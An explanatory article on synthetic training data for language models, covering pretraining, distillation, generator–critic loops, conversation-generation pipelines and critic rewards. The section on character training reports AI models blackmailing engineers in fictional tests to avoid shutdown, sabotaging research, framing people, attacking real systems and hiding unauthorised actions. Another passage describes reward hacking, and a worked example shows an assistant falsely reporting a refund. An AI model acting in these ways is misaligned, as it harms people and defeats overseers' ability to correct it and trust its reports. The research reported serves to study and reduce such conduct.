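# Synthetic Data from AI Models: Training, Evaluation and Generator–Critic Loops

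## Synthetic data, critics and training: the basic ideas

Synthetic data is training or test material produced by a generative model, while real data comes from people or from the world. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and its synthetic data can be almost any kind of text, such as an encyclopedia-style article, a customer-service conversation, comments on an essay or a set of exam questions. Training on synthetic data is now common. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by European law, lists three earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) as sources of its training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and images, some of them from models the company has not put on the market. Since January 2026, section 3111 of the California Civil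 Code has required most developers of generative AI to state publicly whether they used synthetic data.

A language model can draw only on its training and its prompt. It can recombine that material, reason from it or guess, but it has no information about an event that left no trace in either. So it matters where information from outside the generating model enters a synthetic dataset. That information can come from documents in the prompt, from people or from a check against the world, though some synthetic datasets include none.

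### How developers build a language model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Developers collect a very large set of documents and cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights to raise the probability of the token that followed. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average penalty. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

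Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of training the *Olmo 3* models, which makes them a convenient example. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering (a stage called midtraining), and then trained the models to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and everything after them, called post-training, took about nine.

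Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since documents also contain lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it on pairs of prompts and good responses, with the same next-token penalty as before. People wrote roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that modern systems often train on millions of examples, some human-written and some synthetic.

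Imitation is limited because the examples contain no information about the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning provides that information by scoring the model's outputs and shifting the model towards those that score higher. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, which uses responses that someone else provides, from reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own generations. In a sense, then, reinforcement learning always trains on model-written text, and the score comes from elsewhere.

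That score can come indirectly from people. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure behind InstructGPT. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to update the language model's weights. When answers are clearly right or wrong, developers can replace the reward model with a fixed rule, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

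Another approach takes less compute and trains the model directly on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimization, the best-known method of this kind, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, while a fixed reference model limits how far the weights can drift. It needs no reward model, and the model writes no new answers during training. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model first with supervised fine-tuning on examples that included synthetic ones with long written reasoning, then on preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning.

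Distillation, which can be used at more than one of these stages, trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or behaviour of another, the teacher, usually to get most of a large model's ability at lower cost. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases by what the developer can get from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the next word in a reply a 60% chance of being "refund", 30% "exchange" and 10% "voucher". A developer with access to these probabilities can train the student to match all three. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for each token, p is the student's, and the sum is over all possible tokens. A developer who buys access to a commercial model often gets only the text, which here probably contains "refund" and no information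 about the alternatives. Then q is set to 1 for that token and 0 for the rest, the formula reduces to −log p, and distillation becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data.

### Sorting synthetic data

The term's boundaries are less clear than the definition suggests. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) counts data as synthetic when it is made for training a model directly on another model's outputs, including through distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. It excludes using AI to clean or enrich data, such as by adding descriptions to images. A web page rewritten by a model falls between the two, but researchers generally treat it as synthetic. For example, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) includes a prompt for rewriting a document as a full article in Wikipedia-style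 English, with the same content. This wider usage is more helpful here, and it also covers test material.

Four questions sort most cases: who writes the data, what they write, where outside information enters, and who checks the result.

The model that writes synthetic data may be a stronger teacher, an earlier generation of the same family (as with OpenAI's GPT-5 models), or the model being trained. In self-distillation, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, a model produces candidate solutions, a check removes the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. The student can also write while the teacher scores, which corrects the student on the kind of text it actually produces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) separates data that developers generate before training, data that they generate during training (when the writer keeps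 changing), and harder problems that they generate afterwards, often from tasks that the model failed. Developers can also collect synthetic data unintentionally, because web pages now contain a good deal of AI-written text.

Models write data for every stage described above. They write documents for pretraining. In the talk *The Messy Reality of Scale*, Abdin and McHardy (2026) put the synthetic share of pretraining data at 13% for Laguna XS.2, a coding model from their company, Poolside. Models also write conversations for supervised fine-tuning, critiques, preference labels, and whole records of actions and results for agents, which are models that act through software tools. They write tests too, partly because fixed public tests tend to leak into training data and lose their value. Tests can also become training data. For example, developers who generate hostile prompts to find a model's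 weaknesses often train the model on the same prompts later.

Outside information most often enters through source documents. *FineInstructions* (Patel and Raffel, 2026) turned human-written documents into billions of instruction–answer pairs by matching the documents to instruction templates. Most of the facts in these synthetic pairs come from the people who wrote the documents. People can also add information directly by editing or discarding a model's drafts. Selection adds information less obviously. If a model writes 100 programs and a computer runs them all, the record of which ones work is new information, even though nobody has added any text. Distillation is a mixed case because the teacher's knowledge comes from outside the student but not from outside the teacher. The student can gain a great deal from it and still inherit all the teacher's mistakes.

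### Generators and critics

A person, a simple program or another model may check the output, or it may go unchecked. When a model does the checking, the generator is the model or agent that produces the output, and the critic is any model that assesses it. Critics do at least three different jobs, which writers often fail to distinguish.

A customer bought headphones 40 days ago and wants the money back. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days. A generator drafts this reply: "I'm sorry the headphones weren't right for you. I've refunded the full price, and you should receive it within five working days."

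A discriminator is a critic trained to tell which of two sources an output came from. Here the developer would collect replies from the shop's experienced staff and from the generator, and train the discriminator to tell them apart. It might give the draft an 80% probability of having been written by staff. Staff send friendly refund notices every day, so the draft resembles their replies, and nothing in particular trains the discriminator to respond to the date of purchase. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also uses a discriminator, which trains against a generator while the generator trains against it.

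A judge scores or ranks outputs, either for general quality or against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Suppose the rubric covers politeness, clarity, and whether the customer learns what happens next. The draft does well on all three and might score nine out of ten. Given two drafts, the judge can pick the better one, which creates a preference pair without human labelling.

A verifier decides whether an output is correct or acceptable. Here it compares 40 days with 30 and rejects the draft. It would accept "No refund, you are too late", though the judge would mark that reply down for being curt.

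These are roles, and one language model can fill several of them under different prompts. If the rubric included a line about the refund policy, the judge would do some of the verifier's work. The roles differ more deeply in the outside information they rely on. The discriminator relies on a file of real staff replies, the judge on the rubric and whatever it learned in training about good answers, and the verifier on the policy and the order record. Without the order record, the verifier can only assess whether the reply sounds plausible.

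A synthetic record can therefore pass verification without being factually accurate. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a record in which an agent looks up the weekend weather in Leiden and advises on an umbrella. The verifier confirms that the agent called the weather tool properly, that the request matched the user's question, and that the advice fits the forecast. But a model may have simulated the forecast too. The record is then consistent and useful for teaching an agent how to call a tool, but it contains no information about the weather in Leiden.

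A critique is written feedback that explains what is wrong and often how to fix it, so it gives more information than a probability, score or verdict. For the headphones, it might read, "The order is 40 days old and the policy allows 30. Withdraw the refund and offer store credit." Developers can use any kind of critic to filter a data set, to supply the score in reinforcement learning, or to send a draft back for another attempt without any training.

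### Why developers generate data

Developers use synthetic data partly because human text is running short. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a 2024 projection by Villalobos and colleagues that gives 2028 as the median year in which developers will exhaust the stock of public human text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents synthetic data as the latest answer to that shortage. In post-training, the motive is more often cost. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* attributes the success of synthetic data in post-training to narrow aims, for which a model can produce many examples while human annotation is expensive or slow. The saving is smaller if people still have to check the results.

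Generation can also produce examples of situations that are rare in real records. OpenAI reports using specialised models to produce data for domains, languages, tasks and formats where it is comparatively scarce. Generating data also gives developers control over style, difficulty and coverage. For example, a shop's archive may hold only three conversations with customers who missed the refund deadline by one day. A developer can ask a model for 500, vary the customer's mood and the product, and leave out real names and addresses.

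Not every developer uses synthetic data in pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data and no synthetic text. The company also tried to filter AI-written material out of the data it collected. It did not train the model to imitate other companies' models, because it believes that abilities gained by imitation are harder to steer and less robust. Later training stages used reinforcement learning and self-distillation, so the model did learn from its own output once feedback was available. OpenAI still hires experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, which suggests that synthetic data has not replaced human data even where developers use it heavily.

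Synthetic data raises two main worries. The first is that errors and sameness in generated text may build up as models train on one another's output. Severe cases of this are called model collapse. The second is that a critic that is itself a model may make the same mistake as the generator and so miss it.

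## Generating conversations to train on

Early methods for generating training data produced single exchanges. Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a small set of example tasks. A language model reads them and writes new instructions, with an answer and any necessary input for each. A filter discards the poor ones, and the rest are used for supervised fine-tuning. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) note in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* that most later pipelines for instruction data follow the same order. This data teaches a model to answer one request. An assistant that handles refunds, for example, also has to ask what the customer means, look up the order and keep track of what it has already done, so it needs training examples with several turns and working tools.

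Companies that run such assistants have logs of real conversations, but these contain payment details and other private data. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, give this as one reason for building StateGen, a PayPal system that generates whole conversations, including tool calls. Another is the cost of human annotation. They estimate that an annotator produces 10 to 40 examples an hour, most of which fail quality review.

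### From seed material to training set

The pipelines of 2026 differ in detail but share most of these steps, shown here for a customer-service assistant.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Seed material | Company policies, tool definitions, sample text | Topics and constraints |
| Scenario | Topics and constraints | The customer's goal, the facts each side has, the correct outcome |
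| Persona | Randomly drawn traits | A character description |
| User simulator | Goal, character, conversation so far | The customer's next message |
| Assistant | Instructions, tool list, conversation so far | A tool call or a reply |
| Simulated tools | The tool call and the company's records | A result and updated records |
| Judge | The full conversation and the correct outcome | Scores with reasons |
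| Filter | Scored conversations | The training set |

Outside information enters mainly through the seed material, such as a company's actual refund policy. The model invents much of the rest, and an error in the scenario affects every later step. For instance, a model may write a scenario about a customer who disputes a charge but leave the charge out of the company's records. The resulting conversation can look plausible and still teach the assistant to discuss a transaction that does not exist. Khedar and colleagues therefore use a program to compare the customer's facts with the records, then ask one or more models whether the goal is achievable and the details are consistent.

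StateGen also looks for duplicates by flagging pairs of scenario descriptions with a similarity of 0.85 or more. Similarity is 2M/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two descriptions and M is the total length of the passages that match. But the main collection of 49,331 conversations comes from only 312 scenarios, or about 158 conversations per scenario, so much of the variety has to come from the personas.

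A StateGen persona has 23 traits: six demographic ones, such as age bracket, twelve behavioural ones, such as patience, and five emotional states. Each behavioural trait is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random near a value that a person chose for that type of customer. The program converts the number to low, medium or high and adds a matching instruction to the user simulator's prompt. Emotions also depend on the scenario. For example, a disputed charge raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20. The share of conversations in which the assistant achieved the goal varied by customer type, from 51.2% to 67.0% across eight types.

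Meta built more elaborate characters to train a small model for agents. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model expands demographic details and personality scores into a profile with an occupation, hobbies and habits. For some profiles, the model also reads a randomly chosen text and invents a person who could have written it, which can add variety that the model would not produce unprompted. The pipeline then gives each character 10 to 14 contacts, weeks of messages, a calendar and documents. It generates the data for each application in order, so that an email can refer to an existing contact. It allows only tasks that the available tools and contacts can support.

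Simulated users tend to be too polite, clear and thorough. When Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated conversations for Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, many of their users opened with "Hi there", introduced themselves by name and explained everything in long, well-organised messages. A model then rewrote the messages under instructions to make them sound more human. StateGen instead sets the length and clarity of each message in advance. At its "vague" setting the customer writes 3 to 15 words and never names the request, so the assistant has to ask a question before it can choose a tool. (Unrealistic users cause a different problem when they serve as tests, because they can make an assistant look better than it is.)

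A conversation can also become incoherent even when every message reads well. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *UniToolCall* that this often happens when nothing constrains the generator, and that general fluency scores don't detect it. They require each user message after the first to reuse a concrete value from the previous turn, such as a transaction number. A program checks for the value and, if repeated attempts leave it out, adds it to the start of the message. A model also checks that the value serves a purpose in the new request.

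The simulated tools are usually language models too, and they can contradict themselves. One may return an order in the second turn and report in the fourth that no such order exists. StateGen prevents this with a shared record of the simulated world. For each tool call, the tool simulator writes a result based on the call and the current record. A separate model, the state manager, then uses the call and the result to update the record. A fact may enter the record only if the scenario contained it or if a tool with permission to change records created it.

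Khedar and colleagues credit the shared record with a mean score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results. In a second collection, about customer relationship management, the mean was 8.62. These scores are limited evidence for the shared record's effect, because the researchers report no comparison without it and the scores measure whether the assistant invented anything, not whether the tools contradicted each other. They also haven't calibrated the judge against human ratings. The state manager is a language model, and they acknowledge that complicated updates may introduce subtle inconsistencies.

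StateGen's judge scores eight criteria separately because a conversation can do well on one and badly on another. In the main collection, the score for achieving the customer's goal averaged only 5.52 and correlated weakly (about 0.21) with the score for avoiding invented material. Separate scores let developers select conversations for a particular purpose, such as training reliable tool use. For distillation, Khedar and colleagues suggest keeping the top tenth of conversations by judge score. They also suggest using a judge from a different model family than the assistant, to reduce bias towards the assistant's style.

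Meta's filter removes failed tasks, duplicates, incoherent text and "fourth-wall" breaks, where the text reveals that the situation is simulated. It also removes false successes, where the agent reports a result it did not achieve. If an agent reaches its goal after a bad tool call, Abtahizadeh and colleagues keep the conversation but exclude that call from the training loss. The mistake remains as context for the recovery, but the student does not learn to imitate it.

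### A worked example

In one scenario for the shop with the 30-day refund policy, the records contain one order, for a desk lamp that cost $38 and arrived 12 days ago. The customer knows that the lamp flickers and wants the money back. The correct outcome is a $38 refund in the records. The persona is a 58-year-old with little patience who writes short messages and rarely begins with the request.

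The customer opens with "that lamp is driving me mad". The assistant apologises, then asks what is wrong and which email address is on the order. The customer gives the address and adds, "flickers. just want my money back". The assistant calls the order-lookup tool, and the tool simulator returns the item, price and delivery date. The assistant replies, "I'm sorry about the lamp. I've refunded $38 to your card, and you should have it within five days."

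The reply is friendly, clear and in line with the policy, so the judge gives it 9 out of 10 for communication. But the assistant never called the refund tool, and the records still show no refund. The judge's prompt includes the tool calls and the correct outcome, so the judge gives 2 for achieving the goal, 3 for tool use and 1 for avoiding invented results, and the filter drops the conversation.

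In a second run, the assistant calls the refund tool before sending the same reply. The simulator confirms the refund and the state manager updates the record. The scores on those three criteria rise to 9 or 10, so the filter keeps this conversation. A developer could also use the two runs as a preference pair, an extension Khedar and colleagues plan to add.

### Starting from web pages or tool results

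Research agents, which search the web and write answers with citations, need tasks about real things, whereas the lamp scenario needed only a consistent set of invented facts. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts with trending search terms from Google Trends. A model browses the web for related information and arranges what it finds into a rubric tree. Each leaf of the tree is a pass-or-fail requirement that can be checked automatically, such as a correct fact or a source that supports a claim, and each branch combines the scores below it. After building the tree, the model turns it into a question. For factual tasks, a second model writes a program that scores answers against the tree. Each question therefore comes with a marking scheme, and both draw on information from outside the model.

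A teacher model then attempts the tasks. For factual tasks, Xie and colleagues keep only attempts with a perfect score, and a teacher that falls short gets another try with the detailed marks as a hint. For open-ended reports, a judge scores the teacher's report and a reference report under the same rubric. The final score is the teacher's mark divided by the sum of the two marks. The threshold is 0.475, so a report can pass with about 90% of the reference's mark. The model that created the task also wrote the reference and most of the rubric, so the standard depends much more on a model's judgement than it does for factual tasks.

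The resulting set has about 8,000 tasks. After training on this material, including a stage of reinforcement learning, the largest QUEST model scored 64.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It outperformed OpenAI's Deep Research.

Ouajdi and colleagues reverse the usual order more completely, running the tools before any user request exists. They argue that a request written first may sound reasonable but need a tool, a setting or data that isn't available. A model first catalogues what each tool does, needs and returns. A model then drafts a general plan, such as finding a company, retrieving its accounts and calculating its growth. A search algorithm fills the plan with specific tools whose inputs and outputs fit together, and a program runs them. If the calls succeed and a model finds the sequence coherent, the model writes three requests that the sequence would answer,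 from explicit to vague, along with reference answers. In the lamp example, the pipeline would look up the order and issue the refund first, then invent the customer.

Of 3,203 traces (records of tool calls and their results), 2,587 (80.8%) were valid, compared with 15% for Toucan, a pipeline that generates the tasks directly. An accepted trace cost about $0.05, compared with $0.12 for Toucan. Some of the difference in validity may arise because the search had already rejected incompatible combinations of tools before the program ran anything, so they were not counted as invalid traces.

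The evidence about training is less clear. Ouajdi and colleagues fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on data from each pipeline. Their data produced larger gains in choosing the right tools, while Toucan's produced a larger gain in how often the model completed an answer (23 percentage points against 19.5). But they tested each model on its own pipeline's benchmark and warn that the comparison is not controlled. The results support execution-first generation as a more efficient way to get valid traces, but they do not establish that it trains better agents. Because the tools can fulfil every request in the data, developers would need other examples to teach an agent when to say that it cannot help.

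A separate experiment tested whether a student should imitate the written reasoning in these examples. Before fine-tuning, a 9-billion-parameter model completed an answer on 53.5% of test tasks. This rose to 86% when the model was trained to imitate only the tool calls and answers, but fell to 17.5% when it was also trained to imitate the reasoning. Ouajdi and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may be at fault because a model wrote it after the tool calls to justify them. Completion is also a weak measure of quality, since even the version that scored 86% reproduced only about 8% of the numbers in the reference answers.

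### Conversations that shape character

Developers also generate conversations to change how a model behaves when it faces an ethical conflict. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem to a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that when Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

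Researchers first tried to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) by training it on similar situations. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A judge selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent resisted the unethical option. Training on these transcripts cut the average rate of misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

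The next version used the same kind of scenario but added instructions to the prompt when Claude generated the responses. The most effective instructions told it to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Kutasov and colleagues removed the instructions before training, so the student learned the behaviour without the prompt. These responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

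A dataset of 3 million tokens of "difficult advice" conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

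To produce this data, Claude drafted a user's request, reviewed and rewrote it, and drafted a response. It then rewrote the response using a prompt that included the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Leaving out this last rewrite raised the misconduct rate to 19%, while leaving out the rewrite of the request raised it only to 2%. The constitution is the clearest source of outside information in the process, but the experiment does not separate its effect from the benefit of writing a second draft.

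Kutasov and colleagues also generated documents that resemble pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large mixture of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same material in question-and-answer form, and the improvement in behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning. They also made a simpler change, adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises for reinforcement learning. The model then improved somewhat faster on the misconduct tests, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

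Kutasov and colleagues used a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct, to find out whether the improvements were general. Training on test-like scenarios lowered the test scores but did not reduce misconduct on the held-out audit measures. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result. They conclude that training on cases like the test probably fixes a symptom but not the broader failure. Such training also makes the test less useful as a warning, since a model can pass it and still behave badly elsewhere.

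They emphasise that models need to learn the reasons for good behaviour, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger test-like dataset also contained ethical reasoning and the model trained on it still did worse on the audit. The difference between training and test probably matters too. A model can learn little about the right move in the blackmail test from conversations about someone else's dilemma, so any improvement on that test has to come from something more general. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmails anyone in the test but misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

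Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. According to Lindsey, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

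The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they caution that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would act harmfully. Their results also include a sign of incomplete generalisation. Models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

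## Using written critiques for training

A critique can improve a single answer if the generator uses it to revise. To make the improvement last, developers turn the exchange into training data. They can train the generator to imitate its revision, or to prefer the revision to the original draft. They can also train the critic to write better critiques.

### From a critique to training records

In the headphones example, the generator's draft reply to the customer read, "I've refunded the full price", and the critique ended with, "Withdraw the refund and offer store credit." Given both, the generator might revise the reply to, "I'm sorry the headphones weren't right for you. You bought them 40 days ago and our refund period is 30 days, so I can't return the money, but I can offer you store credit." A developer can make three records from this exchange.

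| Purpose | Input | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of the generator | Customer's message, order record, refund policy | The revision |
| Preference training of the generator | The same | The revision as preferred, the draft as rejected |
| Training the critic | The same, plus the draft | The critique |

The first record leaves out the draft and the critique, so the student learns to give the revised answer straight away. Revisions are sometimes worse than the drafts, so the developer needs to check which is better before labelling a preference pair. To train the critic, the developer can use the critique as an example to imitate, or sample several critiques and reward the best.

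The order record has to be in the generator's input as well as the critic's. If only the critic had it, the student would learn to state purchase dates that aren't in its input.

### Critiques based on written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of having a model critique and revise its answers against written principles. The researchers wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to handle harmful requests well without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then gave it a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble.

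Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each round, and collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The second stage used AI-generated preference labels. The fine-tuned model gave two answers to each prompt, and a second model chose the less harmful one in a multiple-choice question that quoted a principle. The label recorded the second model's confidence, so a pair might count as 70% to 30% rather than as a clear win. The reward model for reinforcement learning was then trained on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Human views about harm therefore entered mainly through the principles, a few worked examples and the pretraining data.

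In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting model was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

When Bai and colleagues skipped the critiques and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse but large ones did about equally well. The critiques from their largest model were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to see. Too much reinforcement learning caused reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.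 The over-trained models added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

Anthropic has built on this method since 2023. Its current principles are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer document whose listed authors include several Claude models. Claude uses the document to write training data, such as the "difficult advice" conversations described earlier, and to rank possible responses.

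### Critics that help human reviewers

Even experienced reviewers can miss bugs in a program, and a general principle does little to help find them. OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early test of whether a critic could help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes it as a GPT-4 model that reads a question and a program written by ChatGPT, then comments on the passages that look wrong.

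To train the critic, the researchers needed to tell accurate critiques from ones that only sounded good. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, already knowing what a good critique should find. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Critics trained only on unaltered programs, without the outside information that the inserted bugs provided, did much worse, even at finding bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally.

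CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But it also invented bugs much more often. The two tendencies are connected, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by sampling 28 critiques and choosing one by the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage it flagged. A larger bonus led to more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than contractors without help. (Meta-verification, a later remedy, uses a model to check whether a critic's objections are real.)

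The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person looked at the answer again and found in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered its rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that badly. The difference may overstate the benefit of reading a critique, because the people given critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

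OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people reviewing code with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, and that the company was starting to add such critics to its labelling process. But McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the improved labels would produce a better generator. They warned that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

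A later OpenAI reviewer works on much larger programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present it as a way to check AI-written code that people no longer have time to review thoroughly. It can search the whole codebase and run programs, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). OpenAI trained it to avoid false alarms even if that meant missing some bugs, and the company's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) said that it reviews every proposed change to the company's own code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but they do not measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The same model also writes code, so it may overlook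 the kinds of mistake it makes itself. Searching the codebase and running tests reduces that risk by giving the model information it did not already contain.

### How to reward a critic

Paying people to rank critiques is expensive, so developers look for automatic signals. The simplest approach is to train the critic to imitate teacher models. *CriticGen* (2026) trains its critic entirely by supervised fine-tuning on teachers' critiques and revisions, and keeps a teacher's score only when several teachers agree. Requiring agreement removes some random errors, but not mistakes that the teachers share.

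Reinforcement learning needs a score for each critique, and neither of the two obvious ways to produce one is reliable. If a judge rates the critique itself, a critique can score well for being specific, accurate and well written, yet ask for changes that the generator cannot make. If the judge rates the revision instead, the critic may get credit for improvements that a capable generator made while ignoring the critique. For example, if the headphones critique were only "Please check this again", the generator might reread the policy and fix the refund by itself, and the critic would get full marks.

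Rewarding a critic for the generator's revision causes problems even when a program can check the answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on mathematics problems with known solutions and kept the generator fixed. When they rewarded a correct revision, or an increase in correctness, the critic left right answers alone but corrected few wrong ones. They then gave 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and nothing if the revision was wrong. With this reward, the critic led the generator to change more correct answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers, but worse at judging the other kind.

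Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 point if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever happens to the revision. The second stage also rewards useful advice:

reward = (1 if the revision is correct) + β × (1 if the verdict is correct)

The weight β maintains the critic's incentive to give accurate verdicts, and a further penalty keeps the critic close to the first-stage model.

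On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator got 45.7% right without a critic. After revising its answers, it got 53.9% right with the best critic rewarded only for outcomes and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the outcome-only critic. Removing either stage lowered a smaller generator's accuracy, from 48.6% to 47.6% without the first stage and to 45.9% without the second. The benefit shrinks when the generator is much stronger than the critic. A 72-billion-parameter generator improved only from 79.1% to 80.3% on a similar test.

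Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o check 600 critiques against reference solutions. GPT-4o found that 96.2% gave the right verdict on the original answer and rated 93.3% as high quality. But the sample included only critiques that had led the generator to correct a wrong answer, so it left out any that had misled the generator or failed to help. The 85.2% figure is therefore a better guide to how often the critic's verdict is right.

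### Critiques without an answer key

Essays and research reports have no answer key, so neither stage of Critique-RL applies directly. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a larger critic would help. On 1,000 tasks from the WritingBench benchmark, they had the same generator revise the same draft after reading a critique from either a smaller or a larger model. In each of five comparisons, a judge rated the larger model's critiques higher, by 0.10 to 0.33 points on a 10-point scale. The resulting revisions scored only 0.02 to 0.15 points higher, and two of the generators followed the larger critic's advice less closely. Using a larger model to revise, with the critique unchanged, added 0.31 to 0.56 points.

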